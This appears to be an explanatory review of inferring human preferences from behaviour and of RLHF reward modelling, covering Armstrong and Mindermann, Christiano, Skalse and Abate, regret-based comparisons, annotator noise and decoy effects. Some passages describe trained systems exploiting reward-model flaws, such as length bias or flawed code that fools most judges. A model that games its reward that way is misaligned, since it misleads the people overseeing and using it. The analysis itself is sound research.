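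The ambiguity matters because a system can't act safely without resolving it. Suppose the option she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. A system that gives her A loses 1 if she wanted B. A system that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average whichever she wanted, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the system does, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

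When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The minimiser's program is the maximiser's with a couple of minus signs added, so they are about equally simple. The fixed habit is at least as simple, because its program only has to list what she does. The theory that people always want to do exactly what they are doing is also at least as simple. It gives each action a reward of 1 if the person takes it and 0 if not.

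A realistic explanation is probably longer than any of these, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one set of experiments, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If realistic explanations are longer, preferring simpler ones will lead to the wrong theory.

This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that people disagree about what counts as rational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice in the Allais problem was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that separates preferences from errors has to include answers to such questions, which adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The proofs also assume a "reasonable"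 programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. They need this assumption because someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

The assumption that people choose near-optimally does remove the ambiguity from the one-choice world. If the woman usually takes what she prefers, she isn't a minimiser and has no habit that works against her. Softmax choice also makes indifference an unlikely explanation, because an indifferent person would pick A ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, starting from a perfect planner raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

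An observer can't learn this assumption from her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because it includes a judgment about what choosing well means. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. They add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But they don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, as many of Evans and colleagues' judges did, so they must already share some normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify.

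Assuming near-optimal behavior in longer problems still allows the theory that people want everything they do. Under this theory, Fred, the reluctant smoker, wants every cigarette he smokes, and this fits the data perfectly. The same theory is nearly true of someone choosing between two small prizes. Learning from simplified settings is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but it applies the necessary assumption of near-optimality where that assumption is most believable.

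### Doing better than people

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, a system can already predict everything a person would do, but it still has to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep. Christiano points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a perfectly accurate model of a human expert leads only to imitation. To do better than the expert, the system needs a model of her mistakes, which he calls "the main affair".

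A radiologist may miss more tumours towards the end of a long shift, and a system that predicts her perfectly will miss the same ones. She may also choose not to report some tiny growths in very old patients because she thinks treatment would do them more harm than good. A useful system would correct the mistakes she makes when tired but keep her judgment about treatment. But both appear in the records as growths she didn't report, and a model can predict both correctly without distinguishing the mistakes from the judgment.

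Christiano argues that machine learning's usual practice of picking the model that predicts best gives no guidance for choosing a model of human error. He also doubts that researchers could write the error model by hand. People's departures from rationality are more than noise, and he thinks describing them all would probably be as hard as describing human behaviour as a whole. It may not even be clear what a perfect version of a person would do. If researchers asked what evolution designed the brain to achieve, the most likely answer would be reproduction, which is not what most people want an assistant to pursue.

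Simplified settings offer a partial answer. When the radiologist is rested, an experimenter could ask her how many unnecessary biopsies she would accept to avoid missing one tumour. The system could then aim for that balance without knowing why she misses tumours when she is tired. It wouldn't need a list of her errors, because it would treat any departure from her stated balance as an error.

This answer is weakest at that last step. If the experimenter's question didn't mention age, the system would discard her judgment about old patients along with the effects of her tiredness. Simpler questions are likely to leave out more of her good reasons. An explicit model of tiredness might do better, because it would correct only the misses that became more common late in the shift.

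### How costly is a wrong model?

No model of human error will be complete, so the case for modelling it depends partly on how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Skalse and Abate (2023) found that the harm varies with the model and the mistake. An observer who assumes softmax choice will still identify the best actions if the person takes them most often and takes each of the others sometimes, even if her errors don't follow the exponential formula. He can also be wrong about α and still rank every course of action correctly. If he instead assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can lead him to wrong conclusions. With any of the usual models, a mistake about how the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can make the ranking wrong.

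An invented example shows why discounting causes so much trouble. Suppose money a year from now is worth 95% as much to a woman as money today. Paying £9,500 now to receive £10,000 in a year leaves her no better or worse off, so she is as likely to accept the deal as to refuse it. An observer who thinks the figure is 90% would calculate that the deal is worth −£500 to her. To explain why she accepts it half the time, he has to suppose that something else about it is worth £500 to her. If the sums were a hundred times larger, he would have to invent a benefit of £50,000, even though his mistake about discounting would be the same.

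*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures these mistakes on a scale from 0, where the inferred rewards rank all courses of action correctly, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a mistake of about 0.5 or more. They also prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, including softmax, two people can behave almost identically but rank courses of action in nearly opposite orders. A tiny unmodelled bias could lead the observer to mistake one person for the other.

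This second result is sometimes less serious than it sounds. If α is 1, someone who likes tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point is enough to make the observer mistake one for the other and get their ranking backwards, but neither person would much mind getting the wrong drink.

The mistake would matter more if the person cared a lot but chose carelessly. With a difference in utility of 1 and an α of 0.01, the percentages would be the same, but getting the wrong drink would be a hundred times as bad. If she cares just as much but chooses carefully, with an α of 3, she picks her favourite about 95% of the time, and only a very large bias could reverse the observer's conclusion. An observer therefore has a reason to prefer tasks in which people choose carefully, even when also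 planning to model their errors.

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. As well as limiting the error in the rewards by the gap between model and behaviour, they show how particular biases affect that gap. Let γ be the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of its value now, with γ_m for the model's figure and γ_p for the person's. If there are n possible actions and no reward is larger than R, the gap is at most:

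2nR·|γ_m − γ_p| / ((1 − γ_m)(1 − γ_p))

The gap must shrink to zero as the model's discount rate approaches the person's, but the guarantee is loose. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula allows a gap of 40. On the scale that Hong and colleagues use, a gap that large would mean that the model gave the person's usual choices almost no chance.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the formula. In one, ten people steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad and tended to crash before reaching it because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then mixed it in growing proportions into a model that assumed nearly perfect play. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model became more realistic.

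In each of these experiments the observer was looking for a single number, such as the position of the pad or the reward for reaching a goal, so he could not invent a £500 benefit to make up for a wrong discount rate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for not examining how often their condition on human behaviour holds. It also objects to their measure of error, because two reward functions can differ very little by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders, as the two tea drinkers do.

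The two sets of results are compatible. A rough model of a person's errors is probably good enough if the observer already knows most of what the person wants and needs to find only one missing number, but it may not be enough if the observer starts with no idea of the person's preferences.

Simplified settings avoid part of the problem. Skalse and Abate's result about discounting doesn't apply when a person's actions don't affect what happens next, as in a single choice between immediate payments. It is harder to avoid mistakes about what people think their actions will lead to. The subject who valued a gamble at £8 made only one choice, yet whether she looked risk-averse or risk-neutral depended on the odds she believed.

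### Measuring errors in one task and correcting them in another

An experimenter can also combine the two strategies. She can measure a person's errors in simple tasks where she knows the right answer, then use those measurements to interpret harder decisions where she doesn't. Shah and colleagues did something similar with known rewards, as did Reddy, Dragan and Levine with players' beliefs about a spacecraft's controls.

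The emergency doctor pulls probabilities towards 50:50 and starts treating patients when their chance of a heart attack reaches 10%. The experimenter asks her to value Oprea's mirror that pays 10% of $25, and she answers $4.50, which is 18% of $25. Her answers about other mirrors fit the same pattern, so the experimenter concludes that she gives 80% weight to the stated figure and 20% weight to 50%. This raises the estimate of c, which measures how bad the doctor considers unnecessary treatment, from 0.10 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

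Whether 0.18 is a better estimate depends on whether she makes the same error at work:

| Weight on 50:50 at work | Her real c | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The correction helps if her bias at work is more than half as strong as it was in the experiment, and makes things worse if the bias is weaker. An experienced doctor might well have a strong bias about boxes of money but none about heart attacks, which she sees every week.

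The simulations by Shah and colleagues can't show how often errors carry over from one task to another, because the tasks with known and unknown rewards were grids of the same kind, and each simulated person had the same bias in all of them.

Some of the evidence from real people is encouraging. If Oprea's interpretation is right, his subjects' errors about the mirrors predicted their errors about lotteries, even though only the mirrors had a known answer. But the two tasks looked almost the same, and careless subjects would have answered both badly, so this is weak evidence that errors on a simple task predict errors in a field as different as medicine. The biases in the tilt experiment were also fairly stable, but people did the same task each time.

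Other findings suggest that a correction for error may not carry over from one task to another. Scores on the behavioural risk tasks that Frey and his colleagues compared agreed poorly with each other. Those scores mix preferences with errors, so we can't be sure that the errors differed between tasks, but it would be surprising if people's errors were much more consistent than their scores. A correction might also fail because the error doesn't show up in the simple task. In a two-option version of Zhang and Yu's bandit game, for example, short-sighted planning is optimal, so an experimenter would see no planning error to correct.

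If errors carry over only in part, the experimenter shouldn't correct for a person's measured bias in full. Suppose a bias has the same standard deviation, σ, across people in both settings, and the correlation between the two settings is r. Correcting everyone by the group's average bias leaves an error with variance σ². Correcting each person by her own measured bias leaves a variance of 2(1 − r)σ², which is smaller only if r is above 0.5. For comparison, the average correlation between laboratory and field measures of generosity was 0.14. Starting from the average and moving a fraction r of the way towards the person's own measurement works better than either method, reducing the variance to (1 − r²)σ².

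Tasks with known rewards don't have to be simple, and harder ones may give better corrections. A researcher could recreate Alice's situation by offering £40 for tedious work due in nine days, minus £1 for each day of delay. Someone who is free all week and wants the money should do the work immediately, so if she leaves it until the ninth day, the researcher can use the delay to estimate how she discounts effort. That estimate is more likely to apply to her own deadlines than one based on ten-second choices between sums of money. Getting it would take much longer, and the researcher would need to repeat the task several times, because the subject might have been busy in any one week.

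## What happens when AI systems learn from simple human comparisons?

AI developers already use simple decisions to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two outputs they prefer, such as two answers to the same question. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), developers typically pool these judgments to fit a reward model, a program that scores each output. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

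Comparing two AI answers is much like choosing between gambles in a laboratory, since the annotator judging them has only two options and sees both at once. But the annotator has less reason to choose carefully. A subject in a price-list experiment may receive whatever she picks, whereas an annotator normally earns the same wage whichever answer she prefers and may never use the system she is helping to train.

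### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the softmax formula for two options, with α set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, people should choose A over B about 82% of the time. A third output, C, with a score of −0.5, should lose to B 73% of the time and to A 92% of the time. The formula can therefore predict choices between outputs that nobody has compared.

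To find the scores, the developer starts with guesses and adjusts them to make the real choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. In this example, the error is 0.20 if someone picks A and 1.70 if she picks B. The larger error leads to a large adjustment that brings the two scores closer together. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still uses this method as the baseline for testing new ones.

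### Is comparing easier than doing?

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons between short video clips. Most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, though few could control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one.

If comparing is easier than demonstrating, an observer should expect comparisons to be less noisy. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work usually gave both the same noise parameter, α. They estimated α separately for comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt a robot.

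Like Shah and colleagues, they begin with tasks where the rewards are known. The experimenter tells a person what the coloured squares on a grid are worth, asks for feedback based on those values, and finds the α that makes this feedback most probable. The observer then uses the same α when the rewards are unknown.

In simulations, overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a woman prefers A to B by 1 unit but picks B by accident, and the observer is deciding between her real preference and the reverse. Her slip multiplies the odds in favour of the reverse by 2.7 if the observer assumes α = 1, and by 148 if it assumes α = 5. An observer whose α is too low learns more slowly from her good choices, but a single slip misleads it less.

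Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic errors. Fitting α helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five sets of rewards. People compared routes almost perfectly, so fitting α made little difference to what the observer learned from comparisons. It helped the observer learn from demonstrations, and it helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. This is only weak evidence that comparing is easier in general, because they deliberately made demonstrations hard by giving people slippery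 controls. The study does show that an observer can measure which task people find easier and benefit from knowing this.

Comparisons can also be more useful when people are equally noisy in both tasks. In the simulations, demonstrations gave more information when α was high, but comparisons gave more when it was low. Someone who demonstrates a route chooses among all possible routes. If she chooses nearly at random, she will often pick one that reveals little about her preferences. In a comparison, the experimenter can show her two routes whose ranking depends on which theory of her preferences is right, so even a noisy answer gives some information.

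### What do people judge when they compare?

The Bradley–Terry formula leaves open what the scores measure. When people compare two short clips of a longer task, most RLHF research assumes that they add up the rewards collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play:

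regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total still possible from the end)

Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the difference. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first car has collected more reward because it hasn't crashed yet, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

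To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van gains $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Most moves cost $1 or $2, and there are coins and roadblocks along the way. Here is an invented case in a simplified version, where every move costs $1 and the van can collect each coin once. The van starts six moves from its destination, so the most it can earn is $44:

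| Three-move clip | Reward collected | Best still possible | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the destination | −$3 | $47 | $44 | $0 |
| Drives away and collects two $1 coins | −$1 | $41 | $40 | $4 |

Someone who judges by reward collected will prefer the second clip, and someone who judges by regret will prefer the first.

After removing people who scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects. Regret predicted these answers with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward collected and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward collected, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. But the improvement is small, since these errors mean that the regret model typically gave people's real answers a probability of about 57%,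 compared with 54% for the reward model. This may be partly because they designed the game to make the best route hard to find, so people couldn't always tell which clip had lower regret.

The choice of model also affected what the observer learned. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model more often produced rewards that led to near-perfect driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the model based on reward collected, and without them that model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

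The reward-collected model needs this help because the observer can't learn the value of a single move from comparisons between clips of equal length. If the observer adds $2 to the reward for every move, both three-move clips gain $6 and the comparison between them stays the same. The observer therefore can't tell whether a move costs $1, in which case the van should hurry to its destination, or earns $1, in which case it should drive around forever. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can show which is true.

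An observer who assumes the wrong model may also mistake a means for an end. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, examines this mistake. Suppose people prefer clips in which the van drives north because its destination is there. An observer who thinks they chose by adding up the rewards in each clip may conclude that driving north is valuable in itself. This does little harm while the destination stays where it is, but if it moves, the mistake could send the van the wrong way.

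For now, the distinction matters less for chatbots than for robots. In most language-model training, each comparison covers a single response, so the two models make nearly the same predictions. The distinction will matter more if developers ask people to compare parts of long tasks, such as an hour of work on a spreadsheet.

### Teaching people to match the model

If people don't compare clips in the way an algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's reward or regret next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. In a third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?",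 they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to get people to compare reward collected, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to get them to compare regret.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
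| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then testing in a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's answers matched regret more often than reward collected in every experiment, which supports the earlier finding. Displaying the quantities had large effects, but a developer would already need to know the rewards to do this. Training worked well in the original game, but it had no effect when people had to apply the regret rule to a new game, perhaps because they were tired. They reported finding it harder to concentrate. The new wording moved answers towards reward collected but made no clear difference for regret. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random events to the game, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

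Apart from the first, these experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated those answers as independent, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. Many people also misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 subjects from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 untrained people but only one of the 11 who learned the regret rule, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

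Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aren't trying to change what people want, only how people turn it into an answer. This reasonably describes some of the new questions. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, because a person might be thinking about the coins in the clip or about where the van will end up. A clearer question specifies which judgment the observer needs, but the person still has to make it.

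The training also had people who learned the first rule say which path had "the highest score so far", a question about arithmetic. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People who learned the regret rule averaged 6.3 for their rule. So the first group often chose a path they didn't think was better. Their answers need not mislead an observer who treats them as reports about the score, but would mislead one who treats them as people's overall preferences.

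The observer also didn't always learn more when people's answers matched the model more closely. Training people to judge by reward collected raised the match from 53.7% to 75.5%, but the rewards the observer inferred from their answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with comparing clips of equal length, since they had included fewer of the special pairs that solve it.

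These experiments can't show whether such training would change people's values, because the researchers told everyone what each outcome was worth. Real annotators bring their own views about what makes an answer good. If a developer trains annotators to reward caution and they then choose cautious answers, the developer can't tell from those choices whether the annotators wanted caution or were following instructions.

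### When a comparison stops being simple

A judge can easily compare two options only if she can take in both and see what matters about them. Two short answers about where to eat take a minute to read, but two 20-page reports could take an afternoon. If she skims the reports, she will probably rely on features that are easy to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists length as one such feature, because longer answers look more helpful.

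If every extra 100 words adds 0.1 to an answer's score without improving the answer, a thousand extra words will make up for a whole unit of quality, a gap at which a careful judge would choose the better answer 73% of the time. Training makes this worse by spreading the judge's bias beyond the answers she compared, since a system that learns to score highly is rewarded for writing longer answers to everyone. According to the textbook, training can also lead a system to produce outputs unlike any that the judges saw, so the reward model may have to score them with little evidence.

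Other comparisons are hard because the consequences come later. A viewer can see the danger in the clip of the car heading for the wall, but someone who compares two pieces of financial advice may have no way to foresee a loss. She might prefer the adviser who promises higher returns, and the observer would learn that she likes optimistic advice, when she actually wants to have enough money in thirty years.

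Sometimes the judge can't check the work. Suppose an AI system writes two programs. One is sound, and the other looks neater but has a security flaw that only one judge in five can spot. If everyone who spots the flaw chooses the sound program and everyone else chooses the neater one, the flawed program wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model will score it 1.39 higher than the sound one. Hiring more judges with the same skills wouldn't correct this systematic error.

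The developer could split the programs into short pieces that are easier to check. This would help if the flaw was in a single line, but some flaws come from how the pieces fit together. A judge who checks each piece separately could miss those flaws, just as an observer who values gloves one at a time can miss the value of a pair.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Researchers can measure some of the noise by asking the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare pairs of answers they had already seen. They chose the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If their two choices were independent and every pair was equally difficult, people who pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time would agree with themselves at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement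 could easily be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

People were less consistent when they had originally called one answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out close decisions, which often show the most about a person's preferences.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports more inconsistency in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. It compares pairs of similar questions and answers that the same person rated, and counts the ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of her similar pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, because a small change in wording can turn a harmless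 question into a dangerous one. Ratings are also harder to keep consistent than comparisons, because the annotator has to remember what she meant by a score of 70 the day before.

Disagreement between people is harder to interpret because it may not involve any mistake. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives short answers a score 0.41 higher, just as it would if everyone mildly preferred them. But a system that always gives short answers will disappoint 40% of its users every time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tests reward models that predict a spread of scores as well as an average. This could help a developer find the questions that divide people, but the developer would still need to know which group each user belongs to.

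Several recent projects try to separate mistakes from disagreement before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logical contradictions but keeps cases where annotators agree on which answer is better and disagree on how good each one is. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students compare outputs using written criteria, and discarded 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree. Discarding such samples makes the data more consistent, but a reward model that does well on the remaining data may do worse on questions people find difficult.

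Developers can also have AI systems make the comparisons. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a language model judged 2,400 answers to legal questions, and three other models judged the same answers. Using the other models' judgments instead left the same answer rated better in 91.7% of pairs and reversed the order in only 1.2%. The models agreed less about whether answers were faithful to their sources. They gave the same judgment 84.3% of the time, but would have done so 74.7% of the time by chance.

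AI judges don't get tired, and they may check a long document more thoroughly than a person would. But agreement between them doesn't show that they are right, because models trained on similar data may make the same errors. If they were trained on human comparisons, they may also have learned the human bias towards long answers.

### Other options on the screen

Another weakness of the Bradley–Terry formula is that it gives each output one fixed score, whatever the judge compares it with. Suppose hotel A costs £100 a night and is rated 8.0, while hotel B costs £140 and is rated 9.0. Now add hotel C, which costs £150 and is rated 8.8. B is better than C on both price and rating, but A is better than C only on price. Experiments have found that adding a decoy like C makes people more likely to choose B over A. In the softmax model, a third option can't change how often people choose A relative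 to B.

An advantage of showing people only two options is that no third option can act as a decoy. But some developers ask people to rank several answers at once, because one ranking gives them many comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an early system trained to follow instructions. A weak answer in such a list could make a similar but slightly better one look good.

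In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues responded by modelling how people choose. Their model builds on work by the psychologist Andrew Howes and his colleagues, who treat people as "computationally rational", meaning that they choose as well as they can with the limited information their minds provide. In the model, a person has only a rough impression of each hotel's overall value to her, but she can also compare prices and ratings, though imperfectly. If she notices that B is cheaper and better rated than another hotel, she has some evidence that B is a good choice, so it makes sense for her to favour it.

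The observer sees only her choice and has to infer her preferences without knowing what her impressions were. This inference would normally take too much computation, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They compared two versions of their model with three others, including Bradley–Terry, on four collections of human choices. One version predicted new choices significantly better than all three on three of the collections, but on the fourth, which involved cars with 21 features each, one of those three models did best.

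The more interesting test was whether the models had learned what people thought, as well as what they would choose. In one collection, people had looked at pairs of voting districts and said which was more compact. De Peuter and colleagues used these choices to infer a score for each district, then checked the scores against rankings that other researchers had collected separately:

| Model | Error in predicting choices | Agreement with rankings |
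|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Best rival | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| Computationally rational | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| Computationally rational, with extra context effects | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The agreement score is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A score of 0.162 means the model and the people put about 58% of pairs in the same order, and a score of 0.622 means about 81%. The simpler computationally rational model predicted choices less well than the best rival but recovered the ranking much better. A developer who chose between the two by how well they predicted annotators' answers would have picked the one that was worse at recovering the ranking.

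The test used only six sets of rankings, and De Peuter and colleagues also gave their models some prior knowledge of how people choose, which may explain part of the improvement. Compactness is also closer to a judgment about shape than to a preference. Still, the result suggests that a better model of human error can help even when people compare only two options, as they did here.
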